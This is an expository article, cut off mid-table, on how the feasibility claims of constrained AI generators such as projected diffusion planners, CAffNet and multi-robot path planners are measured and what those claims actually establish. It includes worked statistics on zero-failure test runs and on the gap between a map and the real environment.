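# Verifying that a constrained AI system's outputs are feasible, in experiments and in deployment

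## What it means for a generated output to be feasible

Some AI systems must produce outputs that meet fixed requirements. A robot's path must not run through furniture, and a power plant's settings must keep the grid within its limits. Engineers call such a requirement a constraint and write it as an equation, an inequality or a logical rule. An output that meets every constraint is feasible. Many papers on these systems report that every tested output was feasible, and some prove that the system cannot produce an infeasible one. These results do not necessarily show that an output is feasible in the place where people use it, because the system and its testers usually work from a description of that place, such as a map or a set of measurements.

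*Omobot* (Ahamad, Ataei and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that searches a home for people who have fallen. Before its first use, an operator drives it around with a joystick while a laser scanner records walls and furniture on a flat grid map. The robot then uses this map to find its own way. In a 30-minute trial in one room, it travelled between random landmarks and collided once. The paper does not establish the cause, but it gives an example of how a collision can happen. The scan may capture the stem of an office chair but miss the feet, which reach out further. A route close to the chair is then free of collisions on the map but hits a foot in the room.

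Let e be the true environment (the room, with its chairs as they are) and ê the described environment (the map). The feasible set C(e) contains all outputs that meet every constraint in e. A path x is feasible on the map if it lies in C(ê) and feasible in the room if it lies in C(e). This distinction is the same whether the path comes from conventional software or from a learned generator, which is a trained model that produces candidate outputs. The generator may be a language model, a network that predicts the solution of an optimization problem, or a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample step by step.

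Suppose the robot has a radius of 15 cm, the chair's stem a radius of 3 cm and its base a radius of 30 cm. On the map, the robot's centre must stay at least 18 cm from the middle of the stem, but in the room it must stay at least 45 cm away because of the base. A path that passes at 25 cm meets the constraint on the map with 7 cm to spare and violates it in the room by 20 cm.

If C(ê) lay wholly inside C(e), every path that is feasible on the map would also be feasible in the room. Designers try to achieve this by padding obstacles, which means drawing them larger than the sensor measured them. The map in *Omobot* is padded this way. But padding works only where it is at least as wide as the error, here 27 cm, and it also blocks routes that are open in reality.

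A map can mislead in ways other than showing a chair too small. *Visibility-Aware RRT\* for Safety-Critical Navigation of Perception-Limited Robots in Unknown Environments* (2024) points out that the usual criterion for a collision-free path treats all space the robot has not yet measured as free. The robot's estimate of its own position is also part of ê. In an experiment in *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* (2025), an operator backed a rover out of a narrow tunnel, steering only by the reconstructed map. With the baseline method, the rover hit an obstacle while the map still showed the rover in free space in the middle of the tunnel.

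Research on robots, vehicles and other computer-controlled machines has its own names for the two statements. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) call a proven property of a model an abstract guarantee and the matching property of the real machine in its surroundings an operational guarantee. The first implies the second only if a set of assumptions holds. They collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet assumptions about sensing and perception made up only 8.5 percent of the labels they assigned, compared with 53.8 percent for assumptions about modelling. They interpret this to mean that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it. In the notation above, those analyses assume that ê is close enough to e without specifying how close it must be.

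### How papers measure violation

For an inequality constraint g(x) ≤ 0, the size of a violation is usually max(g(x), 0), which is zero if the output complies and otherwise the amount of the excess. For an equation h(x) = 0, it is the absolute value of h(x). Papers combine these amounts differently, so a result that is small under one definition may not be small under another. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which builds a neural network with a layer that enforces constraints, reports the mean violation, the maximum violation and the percentage of constraints violated. *FSNet* (2025) uses a total over equations and inequalities. *HardNet++* (2026) uses half the squared length of the vector of violations, so a single violation of 0.1 counts as 0.005 and one of 0.01 counts as 0.00005.

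*FSNet* and *HardNet++* both reduce violations in repeated steps, so the violations approach zero but may never reach it exactly, and computers also introduce rounding errors. Papers therefore set a tolerance, the largest violation that still counts as satisfying a constraint, and report a satisfaction rate, the share of tested outputs that meet all constraints within that tolerance. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024) measures feasibility this way for a method that moves each sample to the nearest feasible point during generation. It also plots how a comparison model's satisfaction rate changes as the tolerance grows, which is more informative than a single percentage.

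Five invented paths show how much the measures can differ. Each path has 20 points, and each point must be at least a set distance from the nearest obstacle, which makes 100 checks. One path passes all its checks. The other four each fall short at one point, by 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 30 cm.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the 100 checks passed | 96% |
| Mean violation over the 100 checks | 0.32 cm |
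| Satisfaction rate for whole paths, tolerance 1 cm | 80% |
| Satisfaction rate for whole paths, tolerance zero | 20% |
| Mean of each path's largest violation | 6.4 cm |
| Maximum violation | 30 cm |

An abstract could truthfully report "96 percent of constraints satisfied, with a mean violation of about 3 millimetres". For the same results, it could also report that four paths out of five were infeasible and that one came 30 cm too close to an obstacle. For a robot, the maximum violation matters most because one bad point is enough for a crash. The mean is much smaller than the maximum because it includes 96 zeros from the satisfied constraints.

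The experiments in *CAffNet* show that the percentage of constraints violated can mislead a reader about which failures are more serious. An ordinary network, trained with a penalty for violations, violated 100 percent of the equations in small optimization problems, but its largest violation averaged only 0.027 over five runs. A network of the same type, steering a simulated vehicle past three obstacles, violated just 2.6 percent of the constraints, with a mean violation of 0.01, yet the vehicle drove into obstacles. The sizes of the violations cannot be compared directly because the two experiments use different units.

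### Four kinds of claim

A perfect result can rest on four kinds of claim, which differ in the outputs they cover.

A test score such as "all 1,000 paths were feasible" is a count that covers only those 1,000 paths, on the maps and at the tolerance used in the test. Any claim about another path needs a further argument.

A statistical guarantee bounds the probability of a violation for inputs that come from the same source as the test inputs. Some methods, such as conformal prediction, obtain the bound by calibrating on held-out examples. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead bounds the probability that the next input causes a failure testers have not seen. Testing stops once that bound drops below a chosen threshold. Failures remain possible under either guarantee, but they should be rare.

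A worst-case guarantee is a proven bound on violation, often zero, that holds for every input in a stated range. *CAffNet* provides one for affine constraints, which require that a weighted sum of the outputs not exceed a limit. We write these constraints as A(ê)x ≤ b(ê), with one row of A and one entry of b for each constraint. The network first computes an unconstrained output and returns it if it meets all the constraints. Otherwise, an added layer takes subsets of the constraints, computes for each subset a point where those constraints hold with equality, discards every point that violates another constraint, and returns the remaining point nearest to the original output. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one point always remains if C(ê) is not empty, so the final output satisfies the constraints for any such input, including inputs unlike the training data. The number of subsets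 can grow to 2^m − 1 for m constraints, so they also offer a reduced version.

A per-output check is narrower than the other claims because it covers only one output, but it is stronger in that it does not depend on how the generator was trained or how unusual the input is. A program tests the output against the constraints before anyone uses it. The designer must decide what happens when the check fails. A check can also go out of date. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) makes this point for robots that revise their maps as they move. A condition that held on the old map does not guarantee safety on the new one, so the robot must check again at each update or keep a safety margin.

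The form of these claims does not determine whether they concern ê or e. In practice nearly all of them concern ê, since a computer can evaluate constraints only on data it has. In some tasks the two coincide. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of checking a proof within a formal system, where the formal rules define the relevant world and leave almost nothing outside them that could be wrong. For a chip or a robot, the proof holds within its formal boundary, but someone still has to check whether the model matches the physical object. A model learned from data needs the same check.

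### What zero failures in n tests shows

The simplest statistical guarantee requires only a test run with no failures. Suppose that a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It then passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 3 percent, the system would still pass all 100 tests in a run of 100 about 4.8 percent of the time. Passing all 100 tests is therefore decent evidence that p is not much above 3 percent, but rather poor evidence that p is zero.

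The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The exact bound is 2.95 percent for n = 100 and 0.30 percent for n = 1,000. "95 percent upper bound" means that if the true failure probability were higher than the bound, a clean run of this length would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

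*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials and warns against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no adverse events were seen. The warning also applies to robotics, where trials are slow and samples small. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 percent after 20 robot trials without a failure, and 5.8 percent after 50. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the formula to find how many clean trials a target requires. Bounding the rate below 10 percent takes 29, below 1 percent takes 299, and below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. A busy system might produce 10,000 outputs in a day, and 1,000 clean tests are compatible with 30 failures among them.

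The bound depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the tests are independent. Suppose the 1,000 tests consist of 100 start and goal positions on each of 10 maps, and all paths on a given map succeed or fail together. The run then contains only 10 independent tests, and the bound is 26 percent instead of 0.30 percent, even though the result is still 1,000 out of 1,000.

The other assumption is that conditions stay as they were in testing. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a relevant experiment on a system that warns of unsafe robot trajectories and has a nominal miss rate of 5 percent. The experimenters varied how often the robot started in the upper half of a room. When a quarter or half of the collected data came from such starts, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent, even when the proportion in use changed. When the data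 contained none, the miss rate rose significantly as those starts became more common in use. In this experiment, leaving a situation out of the data did more harm than changing how often it occurred. Changes to the system matter too. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence should name the exact configuration it came from and carry an expiry date, but says nobody has yet validated this empirically.

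Even when both assumptions hold, p is the probability of whatever the testers counted as a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone reading a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If a program checks 1,000 paths against the stored map, the formula bounds the probability that a path lies outside C(ê). The count excludes a collision with the foot of the office chair, and a million more tests on the same map would not reveal it. To bound the probability that a path lies outside C(e), someone has to run the paths in the room or compare them with a much better survey of it.

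### What the CAffNet proof leaves open

A proof for every input has no sampling error, but the gap between ê and e remains. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in the impact statement of their May 2026 paper, writing that their guarantees "apply only to the specified constraints and their feasibility assumptions". The proof does not ensure that the constraints are complete, that the model of the system is accurate or that deployment resembles training and evaluation. For safety-critical uses, they call for independent validation, monitoring and safety analysis specific to the field.

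Each caveat can be traced to the formula A(ê)x ≤ b(ê). If nobody lists an obstacle, A has no row for it, and the network can return a command that satisfies every row and still steers into the obstacle. If someone lists the obstacle in the wrong position, its row contains the wrong numbers. Deployment matters less directly, because the theorem also holds for unfamiliar inputs. But in a crowded room there may be no command that satisfies all the constraints, and then C(ê) is empty and the theorem does not apply. Even a familiar room can change after the scan, and the proof then covers only the room as it was scanned.

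The driving experiment in *CAffNet* could not test any of this. The simulation computed the network's constraints from the same three obstacles that the vehicle could hit, so ê equals e by construction. The network with the added layer avoided all three. Zhao and colleagues leave trials on physical robots to future work.

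## Projected diffusion models and their perfect scores

CAffNet corrects an output once, after the network has finished it. A diffusion model builds its output in many small steps, so a designer can also correct it along the way. In 2024 Christopher and colleagues did this at every step and reported no violations in four tasks, including path planning, which their proofs did not cover. Later tests on other tasks gave much worse results, and two of the three original authors have since argued against part of the method.

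### How a diffusion model produces a sample

Consider a path of 20 points on a floor plan, stored as a list x of 40 coordinates. Engineers train the model on a collection of good paths, to which they add random noise. Some copies get a little noise and others so much that only scattered dots remain. If x₀ is a clean path and ε a list of random numbers from a bell curve, the noisy path at level t is

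x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

The number α_t is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest. A neural network learns from many examples of noisy paths to estimate the score, the direction of change that most quickly makes a noisy path more probable given the training data.

To make a new path, the program starts from 40 random numbers and works down from the highest noise level to the lowest. At each level it repeats one update many times:

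x ← x + γ_t · s(x, t) + √(2γ_t) · ε.

The first added term is a small step along the estimated score s. The second is fresh noise, which keeps the sample from settling too early. The step size γ_t shrinks from level to level, so both terms fade out. Christopher and colleagues use ten levels with 100 updates each, so turning the random dots into a path takes 1,000 updates.

No term in the update depends on where the obstacles are. If all the training paths avoid the furniture, most new paths will too, but some will not, and the model has no information about a chair added after training. A common remedy is conditioning, which gives the network the obstacle positions as an extra input. This makes feasible paths more likely, but the model can still produce infeasible ones.

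### Projecting after every step

Projected diffusion keeps the same update and then replaces the result by the nearest point of the feasible set:

x ← P_C( x + γ_t · s(x, t) + √(2γ_t) · ε ).

P_C(z) is the point y in C that minimizes the squared distance ‖y − z‖². Here C is C(ê), the feasible set for the described environment.

Suppose x is a point that must stay inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and that it starts at (0.5, 0.5). With γ = 0.02 and an estimated score of (20, 45), the step adds (0.4, 0.9). The noise factor √0.04 is 0.2, so random numbers of (1.5, 1.0) add another (0.3, 0.2). The point is now at (1.2, 1.6), a distance of 2 from the origin. The nearest point of the disc lies on the same line from the origin at distance 1, so the projection halves both coordinates and returns (0.6, 0.8), which is on the rim and is where the next update starts.

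If the disc is an obstacle instead, the point has to stay outside it. From (0.3, 0.4), the nearest permitted point is again (0.6, 0.8), but from the centre every point on the rim is equally near. The permitted set is also no longer convex, because the straight line between the permitted points (−2, 0) and (2, 0) runs through the obstacle.

### What the proof covers

The theory in the 2024 paper assumes that C is convex. One theorem states that a step from a projected sample lands no farther outside C, on average, than a step from an unprojected one. This holds after enough updates at a given noise level and under a further convexity condition on the learned model. A corollary adds that the distance for the projected sample eventually falls below any chosen value, because the step size shrinks towards zero. A second corollary states that the method guarantees feasibility for convex sets whatever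 the model has learned.

The last result follows almost directly from the algorithm, because its final operation is a projection and an exact projection returns a point of C by definition. This holds for any nonempty closed set, convex or not. Convexity matters because the program has to compute the projection. A solver that can no longer improve a feasible answer by small moves has found the nearest point if the set is convex, but on a nonconvex set it may have found a different point or failed to find one at all.

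In one of the paper's tasks, images of a material must have a prescribed porosity, which means an exact number of pixels darker than a threshold of zero. Christopher and colleagues list this constraint among the applications where the convex guarantee matters, but the set of images that meet it is not convex. For example, if an image has two pixels and exactly one must be below zero, then (−0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.2) both comply, but their average, (0.3, 0.3), has no dark pixel. The outputs are still feasible because the projection is easy to compute exactly. The program ranks the pixels by brightness and shifts those nearest the threshold until the count is right.

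### How a solver gets stuck

Path planning has no such shortcut. Christopher and colleagues require every line segment of the path to keep a minimum distance from the centre of each round obstacle, and they represent obstacles of other shapes as several circles. They pass these conditions to an interior-point solver, a general-purpose program that starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, using the slopes of the objective and the constraints.

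Suppose three pillars stand in a triangle, and the robot's centre must stay at least 1 metre from the middle of each. One point of the path is at the centre of the triangle, 80 cm from the middle of every pillar, so it is 20 cm too close to each. Any small move brings it closer to at least one pillar and so increases the largest violation. The nearest feasible point is about 1.12 metres away, on the far side of the gap between two pillars. On a straight line to it, the largest violation first rises to about 31 cm. A solver that accepts only moves that reduce the largest violation will therefore stop at the centre of the triangle and return an infeasible point.

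A solver can also run out of steps before it converges. And if the obstacles block every route, C(ê) is empty. The programmer must then choose whether to return the last attempt, try again from another guess, or report a failure. The formula with P_C covers none of these cases because it assumes that the projection succeeds.

Projecting throughout sampling gives the solver many chances, instead of one, to find a feasible point. Each projection can start from the previous solution, and the fresh noise may move a point away from where the solver got stuck. Whether this is enough on a given map has to be tested experimentally.

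### Four tasks without a violation

In the porosity task, Christopher and colleagues cut small patches from a single microscope image and asked for porosity levels far from those in the patches. Projected diffusion met every target exactly, while a conditional model often missed, even when some error was allowed. Correcting only the finished image also gave the right porosity but visibly damaged the picture. Projected diffusion did about as well as the conditional model on FID, a quality measure that compares the statistics of generated and real samples, where lower is better.

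A second task was to animate human figures whose feet neither sink into the floor nor hover above it. The projection sets the lowest point of the body to floor height and fixes the lengths of the limbs, and there were no violations. PhysDiff, an earlier method that relies on a physics simulator, still produced some sinking and some hovering in its best published runs. But its motion was more realistic, with an FID of 0.43 in one of those runs, compared with 0.71 for projected diffusion.

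For the third task, the team trained a video model on objects falling under Earth's gravity and then asked it to generate objects falling under the Moon's. The projection erases the object from each frame and redraws it at the position given by the equation of motion. Every frame therefore satisfied the constraint exactly, while none of the conditional model's frames did at zero tolerance. But the projection and the scoring use the same equation, so if someone had entered the wrong value for lunar gravity, the frames would have matched the wrong curve and scored just as well.

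Of the four tasks, only the planning task depended on a solver to find a way around obstacles. The model learned from paths on a fixed map, and the testers then added obstacles that made some of the training paths infeasible. With one path per attempt, projected diffusion succeeded 100.0 percent of the time on both maps. The baseline, a conditional planner called Motion Planning Diffusion, succeeded 77.1 percent of the time on one map and 53.3 percent on the other. Passing the baseline's finished paths to an optimization solver changed neither figure. The average path lengths also stayed the same to two decimals, which suggests the solver left most of those paths unchanged.

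Christopher and colleagues do not state, in the main text or the appendix, how many planning problems they used to calculate the 100.0 percent, so readers cannot work out the 3/n bound. The problems on each map also differed only in their start and end points, so even a very large number of them would provide little evidence about a third map.

Each path took 383 seconds on average, compared with 0.56 seconds for the baseline, although the code was unoptimized and the solver ran on two ordinary processor cores.

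### When something has to follow the path

The planning test ends with a drawn path. In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) also had a simulated ball or robot arm follow the plan, and they counted a trial as safe only if the executed movement stayed clear of every obstacle. They compared their own planner with other methods, including projected diffusion, which they reimplemented. They gave all the constrained methods an approximate model of how the ball or arm responds to commands.

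| Safe trials out of 100 | Maze, broad | Maze, narrow | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected diffusion | 22 | 78 | 77 |
| Gradient guidance | 4 | 0 | 88 |
| DiRecT | 97 | 94 | 100 |

Gradient guidance pushes samples towards feasibility without guaranteeing it, yet on the robot arm it was safe more often than projected diffusion. These figures are consistent with the earlier 100.0 percent, because the tasks differ and the earlier test did not execute anything. They also do not show what caused the collisions. The projection may have failed, or the plan may have been feasible and the ball drifted off it. Giaretta and colleagues point out that such drift can happen whenever the learned model of motion differs from the simulator's. ê therefore includes both a map and a description of how the machine moves, and an error in either can cause a feasible plan to end in a collision.

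### Feasible proteins that nobody could use

The clearest failure of projected diffusion comes from protein design. In *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints*, Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025) generated protein backbones, the chains of atoms that give a protein its shape. In one task, the global constraints required the whole backbone to fit inside a box while leaving a cone-shaped space free for another molecule. The local constraints applied to features of the chain itself, such as the lengths and angles of the bonds between neighbouring atoms.

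The team assessed realism separately. A design counted as realistic if it contained the helices and sheets typical of proteins and had plausible backbone geometry. A usable design had to be both feasible and realistic.

| Method and constraints | Feasible | Realistic | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected diffusion, box and cone only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projected diffusion, bond geometry included | 0% | no output to assess | 0% |
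| The new method | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

When the constraints included bond geometry, the solver did not converge for any sample at any noise level. With only the box and the cone, every projection worked, but the designs were all useless because atoms had piled up along the walls of the box and the surface of the cone. As in the disc example, a projection moves an outside point just far enough to comply, which places it on the boundary. Atoms are widely scattered early in sampling, so many of them end up on the boundary.

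A model can therefore achieve a perfect satisfaction rate and still fail completely at its task. The constraints described the space the protein must fit in but left out what makes a chain of atoms a protein. Similarly, a path planner could produce a route that touches no obstacle but jumps about in a way that no robot could follow.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which used additional guidance towards the right region. Its correction step also moved helices and sheets as rigid pieces, which protects the features that the realism test measures. The gap between 0 and 97.8 percent is therefore not due only to when the two methods project.

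The new method shows the same trade-off on a harder task, in which a protein had to form specific bonds with a short chain of another protein. All 31,000 designs met the bonding constraints, but only 21.0 percent were realistic and hence usable. For one target, the team also varied the number of correction rounds per diffusion step. As the number rose from one to two to three, the share of realistic designs fell from 80 to 70 to 40.7 percent, while the satisfaction rate stayed at 100 percent. The satisfaction rate alone would therefore not reveal the decline. A "usable" design is one that passed both computer checks, which doesn't establish that the protein works in a laboratory.

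### The dispute over projecting noisy samples

Critics of projected diffusion object that it enforces constraints on partly denoised samples, when only the finished output needs to satisfy them. A noisy path, for example, is normally a scatter of dots. If the program forces it to be collision-free, the network receives an input unlike those it was trained on, and its next estimate of the score may be poor.

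Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, give a small example. Their training points form a ring in the plane, and a constraint added at sampling time leaves two separate feasible regions, only one of which overlaps the ring. Projection made all 64 samples feasible, but 31 ended up far from the ring. Early noise had carried them close to the region that doesn't overlap the ring, the projection put them inside it, and later steps could not bring them back. With the team's own method, JM2D, 60 of 64 samples were both feasible and on the ring.

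In 2024 Christopher and colleagues projected early in sampling because a single correction at the end had damaged the images in their experiments. By then the network could no longer repair what the correction disturbed. With a projection after every update, the network responds to each correction, and later corrections need to move the sample less and less. Their plots show the violation shrinking towards zero as sampling proceeds. They suggested starting the projections later only to save computing time, which has to be weighed against sample quality.

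By 2025 two of them, Christopher and Fioretto, had narrowed the claim. In the protein paper, Christopher and colleagues write that strict constraints on noisy samples "may be reasonable under convexity assumptions", but that nonconvex problems such as proteins need a method that does not rely on them. They attribute the trouble to samples that collect near the boundary and solvers that get trapped when they start from a very noisy point.

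The evidence is mixed. On a simulated robot arm, Jung and colleagues compared JM2D with DPCC, another planner that projects during sampling. In one arrangement of obstacles, 87 percent of DPCC's runs were safe and successful, against 77 percent of JM2D's. JM2D did better in two others, and in a cluttered arrangement it reached 75 percent while DPCC never succeeded. Jung and colleagues say DPCC failed there because the padding it adds to allow for errors in its motion model closed the narrow gaps the arm had to pass through.

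### Correcting a prediction of the finished output

At each step, the network predicts the clean output from the current noisy sample, and the newer methods mostly apply the constraints to that prediction instead of to the sample itself. They differ in how they carry the correction back to the noisy sample and in their guarantees.

The protein method adds fresh noise to the corrected prediction and continues from there. Its correction balances staying near the prediction against moving towards C. A weight λ sets how much the distance to C counts, and η sets how far the correction may depart from the prediction. According to the proof in the appendix, the remaining distance to C is at most 1/√(λη) times the original distance, so if λη is 100, at most a tenth of the violation remains. The violation vanishes only as λη grows without limit, and the correction then becomes an exact projection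 again, which is difficult to compute. The theory also assumes that C is prox-regular, which roughly means that every point close enough to C has a single nearest point in it. Christopher and colleagues concede that protein constraints may not meet this condition, and they rely on their experiments for those constraints.

DiRecT computes the feasible trajectory that best balances closeness to the prediction against any costs the user has set, then shifts the noisy sample by a scaled version of the same correction. Its final step returns the corrected trajectory. Giaretta and colleagues prove that this output is feasible if the last optimization problem has a feasible solution. In practice the solver must also find that solution, and on a nonconvex set this raises the three-pillars problem again. The proof covers the plan but not its execution, so it is consistent with DiRecT's 3 and 6 unsafe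 trials out of 100 in the two mazes.

JM2D does not guarantee a feasible output, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, and in their safety experiments they keep a separate optimization step as a backup. The method completes many candidate outputs from the current noisy sample, checks each against the constraints and steers towards those that pass. This needs no slopes and works even if the constraint is a yes-or-no answer from another program, but it takes much more computation. With 25 noise levels, ordinary sampling calls the network 25 times, while JM2D needs 325 calls for each candidate it follows. HardNet++, the 2026 method for ordinary networks that also corrects in repeated steps, can stop with a small constraint violation too.

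For any of these methods, a program can test the finished output against C(ê) with little computation, since checking a path's distance from a list of circles is far easier than finding a path that stays far enough away. This check catches a solver that stopped early. But it would have passed every useless protein that fitted the box, and it would pass a path drawn around a chair whose feet are missing from the map.

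## Planning paths for many robots on a 4,000-problem benchmark

The 2024 planning test of projected diffusion involved one robot, two maps and an unstated number of problems. *Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models* (Liang, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to up to nine robots moving at once and tested it on 4,000 problems. Its planner, SMD, solved every problem in 12 of the benchmark's 16 groups. The paper describes how the benchmark was built, so readers can work out how much those perfect scores show.

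### What a plan must satisfy

Each robot is a disc on a flat map measuring 2 by 2 units. On most maps its radius is 0.05. If one unit stood for 5 metres, the robots would be 50 cm wide and the floor 10 metres across. A plan lists the position of every robot at a series of time steps, and it must meet five conditions:

- Each robot begins at its start position.
- Each robot ends at its goal.
- No robot moves farther from one time step to the next than its top speed allows.
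- At every time step, any two robots are at least a set distance apart.
- At every time step, each robot is at least a set distance from every obstacle.

The conditions on starts, goals and speed are convex, but the distance conditions are not. If robot A passes robot B on the left in one plan and on the right in another, the average of the two plans may run through B. The distance conditions are also numerous, with 216 at every time step for nine robots and 20 obstacles (36 for pairs of robots and 180 for pairs of a robot and an obstacle).

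Liang and colleagues report that the ordinary projection cannot solve most problems of this size, so they left the 2024 method out of their comparison. SMD keeps the repeated projections but computes them with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds penalties to the objective for violating the distance conditions. The solver may violate the conditions at first, but the penalties increase from round to round until violations no longer improve the total objective.

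A simplified example has a single number x, which starts at 0 and must be at least 1. The shortfall is v = 1 − x. Instead of enforcing x ≥ 1, the solver minimizes

x² + ν·v + ρ·v²,

where x² is the squared distance from the starting point, ν is the price and ρ is a fixed penalty weight, here 1. With ν = 0, the minimum is at x = 0.5, which leaves a shortfall of 0.5. The program then adds ρ·v to the price. With ν = 0.5 the minimum moves to 0.625, and after another update to about 0.72. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining shortfall, so x approaches 1 without ever reaching it. The shortfall drops below 0.01 after 14 updates, and a program with that tolerance would stop there. SMD also raises ρ as it goes, which speeds this up.

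In SMD, the solver still enforces the convex conditions strictly and uses penalties only for the distance conditions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that strong duality, which would ensure that the best penalty weights lead to the best feasible plan, does not hold for this problem. The procedure can therefore produce a plan with a collision.

### The benchmark and the scores

The team made 25 maps of each of six types. Empty maps have no obstacles, basic maps have 10 and dense maps have 20. Shelf maps imitate warehouse aisles, and room maps consist of rooms joined by doors. On corridor maps, two robots have to swap ends of a passage that is wide enough for both at only one spot. The team generated 10 sets of starts and goals for two robots on each corridor map, and 10 sets each for three, six and nine robots on every other map. This gives 16 groups of 250 problems, one for each combination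 of map type and number of robots.

The success rate is the percentage of problems solved without a collision. The table compares SMD with two other planners, MMD and EECBS. MMD plans for each robot with a diffusion model and uses a search algorithm to resolve conflicts between robots. EECBS is a search algorithm that uses no learning and moves robots from cell to cell on a grid.

| Map type | SMD, 3 robots | SMD, 6 robots | SMD, 9 robots | MMD, 9 robots | EECBS, 9 robots |
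|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72.8% | 100% |
| Dense | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 27.2% | 93.2% |
| Shelf | 100% | 95.6% | 93.2% | 44.8% | 100% |
| Room | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 0% | 99.2% |

On the corridor maps, SMD solved all 250 problems, EECBS solved 71.2 percent and the other diffusion planners solved none. SMD used the ordinary projection there instead of the augmented Lagrangian method. An ordinary diffusion model solved 78.4 percent of the problems with three robots on empty maps, but none with six or nine robots on any map. Motion Planning Diffusion, the single-robot baseline from 2024, solved almost all the problems with three robots on empty, basic and dense maps. With six robots, it solved 35.2 percent on empty maps and none on the other maps.

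SMD clearly outperforms the other learned planners. The success rates give less support to the abstract's claim that it also consistently outperforms classical ones. EECBS, a classical planner, succeeded more often than SMD on shelf maps with six and nine robots and on room maps with nine. Outside the corridors, EECBS failed on 42 of 3,750 problems and SMD on 48. SMD did better in the corridors and found shorter paths, while those of EECBS were about 20 percent longer.

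Counting failures by robot instead of by problem would make them look rarer. On dense maps with nine robots, SMD failed on 10 of 250 problems, a success rate of 96 percent. Only 10 of the 2,250 robots collided (0.44 percent), so the success rate by robot would be 99.6 percent. These robots probably hit obstacles, because only one robot collided in each failed problem, and a collision between two robots would presumably count both.

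### What 250 successes out of 250 show

SMD solved all 250 problems on basic maps with nine robots. If the problems are independent, the formula for zero failures in n problems, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1.2 percent on the failure probability.

But the 250 problems come from only 25 maps. If all 10 problems on a map succeed or fail together, only 25 independent observations remain, and the bound rises to 11.3 percent.

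The real figure is probably somewhere in between. A common approximation for clustered tests divides their number by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tests per map and r is the correlation between outcomes on the same map. With m = 10 and r = 0.2, the 250 problems count as about 89 independent ones, and the bound is 3.3 percent. A group with no failures can't be used to estimate r, but the other groups could be. For dense maps with nine robots, however, Liang and colleagues report only the total of 10 failures, which might be spread over 10 maps or all be on one.

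The empty maps have no obstacles to vary, so all 25 are presumably identical and the problems differ only in their randomly placed starts and goals. If so, the bound of 1.2 percent is reasonable, but it applies to only one map, an empty square.

Over all 16 groups, SMD failed on 48 of 4,000 problems, and its failure rate ranged from zero in the easier groups to 6.8 percent on shelf maps with nine robots. Pooling only the 12 groups without a failure would give 3,000 problems and an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate, but this would be a mistake because it selects the groups by their results.

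### What the tests held fixed

These bounds apply only to problems generated in the same way, under the same favourable conditions. Every robot is a flat disc with no load sticking out over its edge. The obstacles don't move, and SMD receives their exact positions. The described environment ê is therefore identical to the true environment e by construction, as in the CAffNet driving experiment.

The team also screened the problems by running a search algorithm on a grid version of the map after drawing starts and goals, and drawing again if it found no solution. This is fair, since planners should not be penalized for failing to solve impossible problems. But the benchmark therefore never tests what SMD does when C(ê) is empty, and a warehouse operator could easily ask for something impossible.

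Screening on a grid may also remove some of the hardest solvable problems. Liang and colleagues ran EECBS on a grid with cells 0.1 wide and treated a cell as blocked if it contained any part of an obstacle. A robot 0.10 wide fits through a gap of 0.12, but the gap usually won't line up with a free cell. If the screening used the same grid, it would have removed most such problems. However, the screening must have differed somehow from these runs, because EECBS failed on 28.8 percent of the corridor problems that had passed it. The screening may have used a finer grid or another algorithm, but Liang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

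Finally, no robot followed the plans, and the scores assume that each robot is always exactly where the plan puts it. Suppose one robot follows another down an aisle at a distance of 0.10, the smallest at which their discs do not overlap, and both move 0.06 per time step. If the leader stalls for one step, the distance shrinks to 0.04 and the discs overlap by 0.06. A projection often places points exactly on the boundary of the feasible set, so a plan may well leave no room for such a delay.

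Even without delays, the plans may be hard for robots to follow. SMD limits speed but not acceleration, so a plan could have a robot go from full speed in one direction to full speed in the opposite direction between two steps. *Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* presents a later planner whose projections include a model of how the robots move, because such dynamics were hard to enforce in earlier diffusion planners.

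### Collisions between time steps

Even if every robot follows its plan perfectly, two robots can collide without violating any constraint, because the distance conditions apply only at the listed time steps. Let the required distance between centres be 0.10 and let each robot move 0.06 per step. The two robots travel in opposite directions on parallel lines:

| Moment | Robot A | Robot B | Distance |
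|---|---|---|---|
| First time step | (−0.03, 0) | (0.03, 0.08) | 0.10 |
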